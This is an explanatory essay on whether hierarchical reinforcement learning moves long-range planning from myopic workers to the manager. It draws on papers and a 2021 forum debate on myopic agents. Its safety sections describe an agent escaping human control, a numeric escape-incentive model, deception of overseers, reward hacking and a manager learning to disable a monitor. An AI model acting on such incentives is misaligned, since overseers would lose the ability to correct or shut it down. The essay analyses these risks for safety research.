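# Whether splitting a task between a manager and workers removes long-range planning or moves it to the manager

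## How a manager and its workers divide a long task

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains software agents on long tasks by splitting control into levels. A high-level controller, the manager, picks a subgoal, which is an intermediate target. A low-level controller, the worker, takes the actions needed to reach it, and then the manager picks another. Researchers developed these methods because a single learner does poorly on tasks that run for thousands of steps. The split also appeals to people who worry about AI safety, since a worker that looks no further than its current subgoal has little reason to pursue plans whose benefits would come much later. The system as a whole may still plan far ahead, because choosing the subgoals may require the manager to do so.

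### Reward, return and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A warehouse robot, for example, might receive 1 when a parcel reaches the loading bay and 0 at every other step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one full attempt at the task).

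Most methods shrink later rewards before adding them up. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the usual measure of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, uses the same formula for the planning horizon. The cutoff is only approximate, because a reward exactly one effective horizon away still keeps a little over a third of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the span that holds all but a chosen small share of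 the total discount weight. If that share is 1%, the span is more than four times as long as 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward delayed by 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

Changing γ alone can change which action is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with forks in a road. In one, the left branch is better when γ is below 0.5 and the right branch is better when it is above 0.5. In another, the right branch brings rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.5 when γ is 0.99. The right branch is better only at intermediate values of γ, where the agent's horizon is long enough to include the gain but too short to give the loss its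 full weight.

### Why long tasks are hard, and what a hierarchy does about it

Suppose the robot needs 1,000 steps to deliver the parcel. It first has to find the reward, which is the exploration problem. If success needs twenty correct choices in a row, each between two actions, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then the robot has nothing to learn from. Once it does receive a reward, it has to work out which of its 1,000 actions led to it, which is the credit assignment problem. Discounting makes this harder, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course notes by Liu, adds that a long task offers many chances for mistakes the agent can't undo, after which it may be far from any useful feedback.

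In the two-level arrangement, the manager issues a subgoal every c steps, where c is the decision interval. With c = 50, the 1,000-step delivery becomes 20 decisions for the manager and 20 tasks of 50 steps each for the worker. The worker earns reward for reaching the subgoal, so it gets feedback even when no parcel arrives. In a version that Liu describes, the reward is 1 when the state is within a small distance of the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The manager earns the task's own reward and explores by sending the robot to different places, which is a far smaller search than trying different sequences of wheel movements. Choosing among courses of action that last many steps, instead of among single actions, is called temporal abstraction. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write that it reduces hundreds of elementary steps to a handful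 of high-level decisions.

The manager can choose a new subgoal at fixed intervals or wait until the worker has finished the current one. Liu points out that, if the manager waits, an agent that fails to detect that it has reached a subgoal can stay stuck on it forever, and one that wrongly detects success carries on as if it had reached the subgoal. A fixed interval avoids both problems, but a long interval c delays recovery from a bad subgoal, while a short one leaves the manager with much of the original problem.

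Klissarov and colleagues stress that a decomposition that fits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. Their example is a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves a lot of learning but stops helping when the agent meets a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Finding good subgoals can also take more data and computation than solving the task with a single "flat" policy, so it is most worthwhile when the agent can reuse the same skills on many tasks.

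### The feudal scheme of 1993

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) modelled the division of labour on a medieval fiefdom. Each manager sets tasks for the level below, has complete power to reward and punish that level, and can have a manager above it.

Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for reaching its assigned subgoal, whether or not that subgoal was a good choice. A worker that misses its subgoal gets nothing, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. Dayan and Hinton wanted this in order to speed up learning, because workers can become good at navigating long before the system first reaches the final goal.

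Information hiding gives each level only as much detail about the world as its own choices require. A worker doesn't receive the task that was set for its manager, and a higher manager gets no information about how a lower manager carried out the task it was given.

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. Managers at the middle levels had five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the present region. Every level used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well things will go after each action in each state. The feudal system started out slower than ordinary Q-learning without a hierarchy, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, and then became much faster. The same pattern appeared when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, since the lower levels already knew how to get about.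 They had made little effort to tune the learning settings and advised care in reading the results, so the maze is better evidence for the general idea than for any particular speed-up. They also acknowledged that each worker has to learn to satisfy every order its manager might give, including the useless ones.

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), a later variant, shows the split clearly in a game with two agents and 12 coloured landmarks. A speaker that can't move sees which landmark is the target and sends messages to a listener, which can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker is the manager, and its reward falls with the listener's distance from the target. The listener's reward falls with its distance from whichever landmark the speaker has named. Ahilan and Dayan trained the listener first, for 10,000 episodes, and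 then let the speaker learn too, with each of its messages lasting 8 steps of a 25-step episode. The speaker learned to name the right landmark every time, and the pair did much better than agents that shared a single reward under two standard methods. The listener's reward never depended on the true target, which only the speaker knew.

### Options, and the equation a manager solves

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave a more general mathematical treatment. It defined an option as a course of action with a policy, an initiation set (the states in which the option can start) and a termination condition (the probability of stopping in each state). For example, the policy for opening a door is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option can start only where there is a door, and it stops once the door is open. A worker pursuing a subgoal can also be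 described as following an option, which stops at the end of the decision interval. A single elementary action is an option that lasts one step.

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP together with any fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, which is like an MDP except that choices can take varying amounts of time. This holds because the starting state and the option's policy and stopping rule determine the expected reward while the option runs, and the probability that it ends in each state after each number of steps. Those quantities are enough to define a semi-Markov decision process, so existing methods for solving such processes can also be used to choose among options.

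Their example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Each move goes in the intended direction two times in three. Each room has two options, one for each exit, which take the agent there from anywhere in the room. The planner starts with the value of the goal, and in each sweep it updates every cell's value using the values of the places the agent can reach from that cell. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, two sweeps gave every cell an accurate value and produced a complete optimal plan.

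When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because none of them ended there. A manager's subgoal vocabulary, the set of subgoals it can issue, limits what it can achieve.

For a manager that chooses every c steps, the equation for the best attainable return is

Q(s, g) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(c−1)·r_c + γ^c · max Q(s′, g′) ]

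Q(s, g) on the left is the return the manager can expect if it issues subgoal g in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. E is the average over all randomness, including any in the worker's behavior. The terms r₁ to r_c are the task's rewards that arrive while the worker is acting. The equation doesn't include the separate rewards the worker earns for reaching g. After c steps, the manager chooses again from the resulting state s′, and "max Q(s′, g′)" is the expected return of the best subgoal available there. The factor γ^c discounts that return because it starts c steps later.

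Suppose γ is 0.99 and c is 50, so γ^c is about 0.6. Sending the warehouse robot to a nearby shelf earns rewards worth 1 during the interval, but the battery then runs flat and no more rewards follow, so that subgoal is worth 1. Sending it to the charger earns nothing for 50 steps but leaves it in a state from which the best continuation is worth 5. Multiplying 5 by γ^c makes the charger worth about 3, so the manager sends the robot there. All of the charger's value comes from the last term. The Q in that term contains another reward sum, another γ^c and another maximum, and so on to the end of the task.

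For options of varying length, k, the number of steps the option took, replaces c. A manager can also learn these values without a model of the world. Each time a subgoal ends, the manager moves its estimate of Q(s, g) part of the way towards the reward it collected plus the discounted value of the best next choice. Sutton and colleagues report that the estimates converge on the correct values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

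Replacing the subgoal with a single action and setting c to 1 turns the equation into the one for an ordinary flat agent. The manager therefore faces a complete decision problem of its own. Its actions are subgoals, its rewards are the task's rewards, and its environment includes the workers as well as the floor, the shelves and the battery. Issuing "go to the charger" is a single action for the manager, and the usual result is that the robot is at the charger. Dayan and Hinton had already noted that a manager's choice of task is very similar to an action in standard Q-learning, and Ahilan and Dayan call a communicated goal "simply another type of action for the manager".

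This simple picture requires the worker's parameters to stay fixed while the manager trains. If the worker is still learning, the same order has different effects as training continues, so the manager has to learn in a changing environment. Ahilan and Dayan trained the listener first for this reason. The manager must also see enough of the state. Dayan and Hinton worried that a manager that sees only coarse regions of the maze may be unable to predict what will happen next, because that depends on details hidden from it, and they thought this could make some problems unsolvable. Either condition can fail in practice, which makes the manager's problem harder to solve, but its reward is still the task's reward.

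### Why long plans worry safety researchers

Many of the behaviours people fear from a capable AI system set the system back at first and benefit it later. Gathering resources takes time away from the task. Deceiving an overseer means behaving well for a while when behaving badly would score higher, and resisting correction risks provoking it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the extreme case, an agent that maximises the sum of all its future rewards. Its best policy includes preventing anyone from turning it off. That may require controlling its power supply and spare parts, and perhaps a good deal of deception before it is strong enough to take that control.

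*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a simple model of when an agent gains by escaping human control. While people remain in charge, they shut the agent down with probability p at each step. The agent can escape at a one-time cost C, after which it collects a reward r at every step with no further risk. With illustrative values of r = 1 and p = 1%, escape adds about 0.8 to the agent's return, before subtracting C, at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It adds about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 900 at γ = 0.999. If C is 10, the agent with γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, has no reason to escape, but the other two do. The model assumes that the agent maximises this return, and a large enough penalty for seizing control removes the incentive at any horizon. It shows how strongly the incentive depends on γ, but not how often a trained system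 would act on it.

Ordinary training may push systems towards longer planning horizons. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce far-sighted agents by default, and that such agents are more likely to hold on to power, whereas short-sighted ones would give it up once they had finished using it.

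This is why researchers are interested in myopic systems, which give no weight to what happens after a short, fixed span. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never works on new capabilities that would take more than N steps to bring a benefit. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception as giving up reward now for reward later. It illustrates this with a button that brings +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that leaves the button alone is making the same trade, so the hope is to build agents that reliably press it. The essay describes several reasons even a myopic agent might not press the button, such as being unsure which time step it is in, and warns that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted reasoning. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a form of myopic training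 against reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), describes a simpler limitation. An agent trained to look M steps ahead can stumble into the first half of a longer exploit, if that half happens to score well by itself, and then finish the exploit within its horizon.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopic training, which makes no updates from outcomes beyond a set time, as a possible safety measure, but warns that a naive version may produce agents that can't plan for the long term. One response is to use such agents only for work that doesn't require a long horizon. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that a lot of valuable work fits this description, such as finding bugs in a codebase or running short experiments, though it also expects considerable pressure to build systems that pursue long-term goals anyway.

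A hierarchy seems to avoid that tradeoff. Under reward hiding, nothing that happens after the subgoal changes the worker's reward, so a worker on 50-step errands would seem to gain nothing by hoarding resources or misleading its overseers for the sake of step 900. The parcel still arrives at step 1,000 because the manager puts the twenty errands in an order that ends at the loading bay, which it learns to do from the reward for the whole delivery.

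## The relocation argument, premise by premise

The relocation claim generalises from the warehouse example. It holds that making workers myopic leaves consequentialist planning, which means choosing an action because of its predicted later outcomes, in place at the manager. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The system reliably reaches outcomes that depend on choices far apart in time.
2. A worker's training signal ends with its subgoal.
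3. Sensitivity to distant outcomes must therefore enter through the choice of subgoals.
4. The manager learns to make that choice from long-run return.
5. A controller that learns in this way chooses subgoals for their distant effects.

If all five premises are true, the manager does the long-range planning. The word "reliably" in premise 1 excludes luck. A robot that always rolls east will reach a charger that happens to be against the east wall, without any foresight. Most of the argument's weak points are in premise 3. It is an inference from premises 1 and 2, and it holds only if subgoals are the only way distant outcomes can affect what the system does.

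### Two rewards at different distances

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. A reward of 1 lies 5 steps to its left, and a reward of 10 lies 60 steps to its right. Taking either reward ends the episode, so the agent can get only one. A reward n steps away is worth its size times γⁿ.

| Discount factor | Value of the 1, 5 steps away | Value of the 10, 60 steps away | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
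| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.018 | left |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.46 | left |
| 0.959 | 0.81 | 0.81 | about equal |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.47 | right |

The two values are equal when γ⁵ = 10γ⁶⁰, or γ⁵⁵ = 0.1, so the preferred choice switches near a discount factor of 0.959, an effective horizon of about 24 steps. A flat agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes left and collects 1.

The worker in the corridor now has a discount factor of 0.9 and a manager with a discount factor of 0.99 that sets a waypoint every 10 steps. The worker receives a reward of 1 for reaching each waypoint and nothing for the corridor's own rewards. For the manager, each 10-step interval multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The far reward of 10 is therefore worth 9.04 when the worker is at the fifth waypoint to the right, 8.18 at the fourth, and 5.47 at the start. Sending the worker left from the start is worth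 0.95, so the manager sends it right six times in a row and the system collects the 10.

Setting the manager's discount factor to 0.9 reverses the choice, because going right is now worth 0.018 to the manager and going left is worth 0.59. Changing the worker's discount factor does not affect where the system ends up. A new waypoint is worth 0.35 to the worker at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.90 at 0.99, but in both cases it is the only reward available, so the worker heads for it.

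This result follows from assumptions about who receives which reward, so it can't show that real systems are built that way. It also leaves premise 5 open. A manager that had learned by trial and error might store 5.47 for "right" and 0.95 for "left" and pick the larger, without working out where any waypoint leads. In this corridor, it would make the same choices as a manager that did work that out.

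### The 2021 dispute over assemblages of myopic reasoners

The closest precedent for the argument is an online exchange from 2021. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) proposed looking for a natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never act deceptively. His best guess was a myopic agent, meaning one that cares only about its next action and not about the long-term consequences. He suggested that such an agent could still do long-range work by imitating a far-sighted process that people have good reason to think safe. His main example was HCH, a theoretical arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

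Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism about AI had prompted the post, objected in the comments. He used the example of designing a molecular machine. He argued that because the machine must have coherent effects over hours and days, designing it is a far-sighted task, whatever the parts of the designing system look like. He pointed out that transistors don't contain models of the future either, and nobody concludes from this that a computer can't plan.

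A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as "some kind of conservation law". If an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, then the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. Under this law, if a large group of myopic reasoners produces such plans, either the reasoners weren't myopic after all, or together they make up a non-myopic reasoner that runs on them. Yudkowsky replied to this summary, "Endorsed."

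Hubinger accepted the principle too, but said he had proposed a single optimizer, not an assemblage. It would reason at length about distant consequences, but only to work out what HCH would do next. Another commenter, johnswentworth, thought the assemblage was irrelevant. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say the non-myopia had been "wrapped up somewhere else", in HCH, which would then be the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that wasn't capable enough. Another commenter, dxu, also trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, compared such proposals to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible step harder to find but doesn't remove it.

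TurnTrout later gave a reason to believe the conservation law. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that always gets you there has to do different things depending on which road is closed. A complicated plan faces many such problems, and a process that carries it out robustly must respond to each of them. The same reasoning supports the demand for reliability in premise 1, because a fixed list of six waypoints no longer leads to the far reward if somebody blocks the corridor. But TurnTrout's argument directly establishes only that behaviour has to vary with circumstances. A large enough stock of learned responses could also achieve that, at least for the problems that came up in training.

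Nobody in the 2021 thread mentions hierarchical reinforcement learning, but a comment under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about learning algorithms that arise inside trained networks, describes a policy that chooses among "tactics", each of which is itself a policy for choosing actions. The commenter was discussing how likely future models are to have this structure, and didn't ask where the planning would happen if they did. The relocation argument for managers and workers appears not to have been published, so the five premises are a reconstruction that applies the principle from the 2021 thread to the standard mathematics of hierarchies.

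The principle requires only that the foresight be somewhere, so it doesn't by itself show that the manager has it. The argument also has to rule out the worker and the person who designed the system.

### Foresight that reaches the worker

The low-level policy in *Reinforcement Learning with Anticipation* (2025) fits the argument's description of a worker. It learns only "how to get to a nearby location", while a high-level component acts as the navigator. Other designs give the worker more information.

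Suppose the worker in the corridor also collects the corridor's rewards but still ignores everything after its waypoint. Its training signal ends with the subgoal, as premise 2 requires, but the manager loses control of it. At the start, the near reward is worth 0.59 to the worker and reaching the first waypoint is worth 0.35, so the worker turns left, collects the near reward of 1 and ends the episode. The manager would have to set the reward for reaching the waypoint above about 1.7 for the worker to go there instead.

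Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a general form of this problem. Their workers receive the task's rewards along the way, so a worker can score well during its own stretch but finish in a state from which little more can be gained. Judging that state properly would require an estimate of everything that comes afterwards. Yan and Lipton avoid this by giving each worker a bonus for finishing in the state the manager set as its subgoal. The bonus is at least twice the largest return possible in an entire episode, so no reward along the way is worth missing the subgoal for, and the worker can leave the question of what comes next to the manager.

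Premise 2 fails outright when workers learn from the final result. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a system of agents that plan trips within a budget, trains its workers on an objective that gives the reward for the whole trip a weight of 0.7 and their local reward a weight of 0.3. Workers trained this way can learn to favour actions whose benefits come after their own part is over.

A worker that looks only one step ahead can still act far-sightedly if its objective includes a score for how good its final position is for the rest of the task. Engineers call this a terminal cost. Suppose every position in the corridor has a score equal to the discounted value of the far reward from there. The score rises with each step to the right, so a worker that looks one step ahead will walk all 60 steps without a manager. The foresight then comes from whatever process produced the scores. *Hierarchical Decision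 Making with Structured Policies* (2026) describes the limits of this approach. When designers drastically shorten the worker's lookahead, the terminal cost has to supply most of the long-term planning signal, which varies a lot from state to state and may be hard to represent.

Older work on hierarchies makes a related distinction. Suppose a robot can leave a room by either of two doors, one 3 steps away and the other 6. Its destination is 20 steps beyond the near door but only 10 beyond the far one. A worker told only to "leave the room" takes the near door and walks 23 steps in total. A worker that takes the destination into account uses the far door and walks 16. The first solution is called recursively optimal, since each subtask is solved as well as possible by itself, and the second hierarchically optimal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*,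 which presents a method for dividing a task into a tree of subtasks, aims for recursive optimality because it lets the system learn each subtask without reference to its context. But as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains, a designer who uses MAXQ can bring in hierarchical optimality selectively by adding the relevant facts, in this case the destination, to a subtask's parameters. A manager that can say "leave by the far door" gets the same 16 steps from a worker that knows nothing about the destination, so whether the manager or the worker needs the foresight can depend on how precisely the manager can phrase its orders.

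Long-run outcomes can also affect the worker through shared parameters. If one neural network serves as both manager and worker, training it on the manager's long-run return changes weights that the worker also uses. The network therefore learns from what happens after the subgoal, even if the worker's own reward stops there. Using a separate worker whose parameters stay fixed while the manager trains prevents this.

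Hubinger's imitator shows a subtler gap, because the subgoal itself requires long-range reasoning. Suppose a manager asks a language model to draft a ten-year plan for a company. The manager gave the order, and the worker's training signal can end when the draft is done, but the worker still reasons about the ten years. Richard Ngo asked in the thread why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals, given that it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably not produce the agent he wanted, and his proposal relied on further steps to inspect and guide the model during training. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is, which makes it hard to check for. The relocation argument is strongest for subgoals like waypoints, which a worker can reach without thinking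 about what comes later.

### Foresight that a person supplies

Suppose a programmer who has seen the corridor writes down the six waypoints and has the manager issue them in order. The system collects the reward of 10 at any discount factor, because the programmer has already done the planning and the manager has no choice to make. If somebody then swaps the two rewards, the system will still take 60 steps but collect only 1.

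Designers nearly always supply some of the structure. The MAXQ paper says that in hierarchical reinforcement learning generally, the programmer imposes the hierarchy. In Yan and Lipton's framework, people provide a "goal function" that maps each order the manager can give to a target state. In their example of a system that writes essays, the manager chooses the next argument and the workers write it out. People already know this division is sensible because they write essays from outlines. Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the policy is only as good as the goal function.

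Even when the possible orders are supplied, the essay manager still has to choose a sequence of arguments that build on one another, and it learns to do that from the return for the whole essay. Yan and Lipton also show that a designer who is unsure which goal function to use can offer several and let a standard trial-and-error algorithm find the one with the highest return. This returns part of the designer's job to a process that selects for long-run results.

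At the other extreme, people can make all the long-range decisions themselves. Donald Hobson suggested a version of this in the 2021 thread. A computer would search through arrangements of about 100 atoms for the best small components, such as the smallest working logic gate, and engineers would then use the components to copy an existing microprocessor design at a much smaller scale. He wrote that any long-term planning about the real world would come from the engineers. The relocation argument doesn't count against this, because it applies only to systems in which a trained manager chooses among subgoals that lead to different distant outcomes. The more of those choices people make, the fewer the manager has to learn to make.

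### What the manager learns from

Premise 4 is true of many systems, but only because they were designed that way. Stanford course slides on hierarchy (2026) list how to supervise each level as a key decision, and cover both imitation and reinforcement learning. A manager trained only to imitate demonstrations gets its foresight from whoever produced them.

*HiRS-Agent* (2026), a system for long remote-sensing tasks, fits the premise well. Its manager first learns by imitation, then from a reward for the whole trajectory. The reward combines correct routing with success on the final task and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary length. The specialists handle the individual tool steps.

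*SCOPE* (2025) deals with text environments, and its manager gets foresight from two sources. The manager first learns to reproduce sequences of subgoals, with a language model as a one-time teacher. Reinforcement learning then trains it to reach the final goal more often and with fewer subgoals. It practises in a simulated world where its actions are subgoals, built by combining a model of the environment with the already trained worker. A manager trained this way may start by repeating the teacher's plans, but reinforcement learning then rewards it for departing from them wherever that helps it reach the goal.

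The manager also learns to maximise return over the whole task when people give feedback only on short pieces of it. Yan and Lipton assume that human raters can't judge anything longer than the manager's sequence of decisions or a single worker's stretch, whichever is longer. With 20 decisions and 50 steps for each, nobody rates more than 50 steps at a time, but the algorithm adds up the ratings of the workers' stretches and trains the manager on the total for all 1,000 steps. Yan and Lipton prove that, if the ratings are numerical, the system's shortfall from the best hierarchical policy is bounded by a sum that grows with the shortfalls on the separate subtasks, so people don't need to rate the manager's decisions. If raters can only say which of two outputs they prefer, they may have to compare the manager's choices as well. Yan and Lipton rightly present short feedback as an advantage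 for oversight, since people can check the work in pieces they can read.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim that planning has moved to the manager is that the system as a whole still behaves far-sightedly. This hardly needs an argument, since premise 1 already assumes it. It is enough to refute the idea that a system made of myopic workers must be myopic, but it leaves open how the manager makes its choices.

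A stronger version is that the manager picks subgoals because of the distant outcomes it predicts from them. This version matters most for safety. In the model of escape from human control, a cost of 10 deterred the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 but not the agent with a discount factor of 0.99. A hierarchy with a worker at 0.9 and a manager at 0.99 has the same incentives as the 0.99 agent, as long as some of the subgoals available to the manager could lead to an escape.

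The argument supports this stronger version on two conditions. The foresight must not come from the worker or the designer, which people can often check by looking at how the system was built and trained. Premise 5 must also be true, which is harder to check. Premises 1 to 4 show that training favours subgoals with good distant effects, but not that the trained manager predicts those effects when it chooses. TekhneMakre argued in the 2021 thread that far-sighted behaviour makes far-sighted thinking the default, that far-sighted thinking makes far-sighted values the default, and that deception then follows almost certainly. Hubinger agreed that a system able to understand distant consequences would by default come to pursue some of them, but denied that it had to. The relocation argument needs only TekhneMakre's first step, from behaviour to thinking. Conclusions about what the manager values,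 or whether it would deceive anyone, need the later steps as well.

The argument does not support the strongest version of its conclusion, that all of the original planning power persists. A flat agent that moves left or right 60 times has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than a quintillion. A manager that can only order "10 steps left" or "10 steps right" has 64 possible sequences of six orders. These numbers exaggerate the loss, because most of the flat agent's sequences are pointless wandering, but the manager cannot make any plan that requires turning round partway through a 10-step interval. The route to the far reward is still among the 64, and a manager with a discount factor of 0.99 still chooses it. If the manager could not order "10 steps right", however, no discount factor would get the system to that reward.

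## Being trained for distant outcomes and planning for them

According to premise 5, a manager trained on long-run return chooses subgoals for their distant effects. But a manager that had only stored the right subgoal for every situation would issue the same ones.

### Selected for an outcome, or searching for it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's parameters. Like the bottle cap, the resulting network often does no search of its own. But training may also produce a network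 that does, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, so good results alone can't show that it is one. When a manager's subgoals lead to high return, we learn something about the search that produced the manager, but not whether the manager itself searches.

A learned optimizer also has its own objective, which can differ from the one used in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects. Similarly, if the loading bay always had a yellow floor during training, a warehouse manager might learn to plan far ahead to reach any yellow floor, even one outside the loading bay.

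Whether training produces a searcher probably depends on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model of this. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. The environment comes in N variants, each of which needs a different policy. If training spends everything on ready-made responses, each variant gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a searcher, which then contributes x bits in whichever variant it meets. The total for each variant is then

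(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a searcher worth 10 bits uses up 400 of it. With 10 variants, ready-made responses get 100 bits each and the searcher gets 70. With 1,000 variants, ready-made responses get 1 bit each and the searcher gets 10.6. The two break even at 40 variants. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but the direction of the effect seems right. Search is much more useful to a manager that faces a new warehouse layout every morning than to one whose warehouse never changes.

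### Three managers and a blocked aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot is at a shelf and can reach the loading bay by two aisles. The west aisle takes three subgoals of 10 steps each, with two waypoints before the bay, and the east aisle takes five subgoals of the same length. Delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The manager's discount factor is 0.99 per step, so the west aisle is worth 7.40 and the east aisle 6.05. The worker's policy is frozen, and it only walks to the next waypoint.

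Three managers could have come out of training here:

- The table manager stores one order for each waypoint. At the shelf, the entry is "west".
- The value manager stores a number for each subgoal at each waypoint, its estimate of the long-run return, and issues the subgoal with the highest number. At the shelf, it compares 7.40 with 6.05.
- The search manager stores a map of where each subgoal leads and where the reward is. It works through possible sequences of subgoals and issues the first step of the best one.

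All three send the robot west, and their records from training are identical.

Now a pallet falls across the west aisle, between the second waypoint and the bay. The robot walks to the second waypoint, receives the order "bay", fails to get past the pallet and is still at the second waypoint when the interval ends. The table manager looks up the same entry and keeps issuing the same order until somebody moves the pallet.

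The value manager does the same if its training has finished, because its estimates are still 9.04 for "bay" and 7.40 for going back. If it is still learning, each failure lowers the estimate for "bay". If each update moves the estimate halfway towards its new target, the manager turns the robot round after five failures. But at the first waypoint, the stored value of heading for the second is still 8.18, so the manager sends the robot straight back towards the pallet. The robot goes back and forth until lower estimates have spread all the way back to the shelf.

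The search manager needs only one failure to change its route, provided that it updates its map. It deletes the link between the second waypoint and the bay, searches again and finds the route back past the shelf and down the east aisle. That route is 70 steps long and worth 4.95, the best return still available. If somebody had reported the pallet before the robot set out, the manager would have chosen the east aisle from the start. If the map never changes, the search manager keeps ordering "bay", just as the table manager does, because its map still includes the blocked link.

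Moving the reward has similar effects. Suppose the company moves the loading bay to the first waypoint on the east side. The table manager and the finished value manager still go west. A value manager that is still learning has to reach the new bay by chance before it can learn to go east. The search manager goes east as soon as someone enters the new location on its map, even though it has never received a reward there.

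### Which of them plan

Only the search manager plans in the sense required by the claim that planning moves to the manager, because only it represents the later outcomes of its orders. Changing its prediction of where a subgoal leads, or of where the reward is, changes its choice without any new experience of reward.

The value manager is the hard case because it compares several subgoals by score, which on a literal reading is a very shallow internal search. Its score of 7.40 for "west" is also a prediction about the future, but only of the total return. It summarises the returns that followed "west" during training and contains no information about aisles, pallets or bays, so news about the pallet can't change it.

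Drawing the line here leaves out managers that do not plan but can still do harm for a distant reward. If switching off a monitor happened to raise the return during training, the value manager and the table manager will both have learned to switch it off. The distinction matters for behaviour that training never rewarded. A search manager with a good enough map could work out, the first time it had the option, that disabling a monitor would help. The other two would need to have encountered that option, or something much like it, before.

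The distinction is also harder to apply to a neural network than to a table of numbers. Suppose the value manager takes a complete floor plan as input and was trained on thousands of different ones. It might then give the west aisle a low value as soon as a pallet appears on the plan. It could do this by recognising patterns, or by tracing routes internally and outputting the result as a value. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its values, and suggest that an ordinary value network with enough capacity could learn something similar. Such a network belongs in the same category as the search manager, even though its last step is to pick the highest number.

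### Five senses of myopia

In the 2021 thread, TekhneMakre distinguished five ways a system can be myopic: in its training, objective, behaviour, thought and values. The table adapts them to a manager, with the end of the current subgoal as the boundary between near and far.

| Sense | A system is myopic in this sense if… | Table manager | Value manager | Search manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | training never rewards it for giving something up now to gain later | no | no | no |
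| Objective | its objective can be scored without tracing distant consequences | no | no | no |
| Behaviour | it doesn't reliably bring about distant outcomes | not in familiar conditions | not in familiar conditions | no, if its map is up to date |
| Thought | its reasoning doesn't use an understanding of distant consequences | yes | yes | no |
| Values | it doesn't pursue particular distant outcomes | yes | yes | no |

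A frozen worker that only walks to waypoints is myopic in all five senses.

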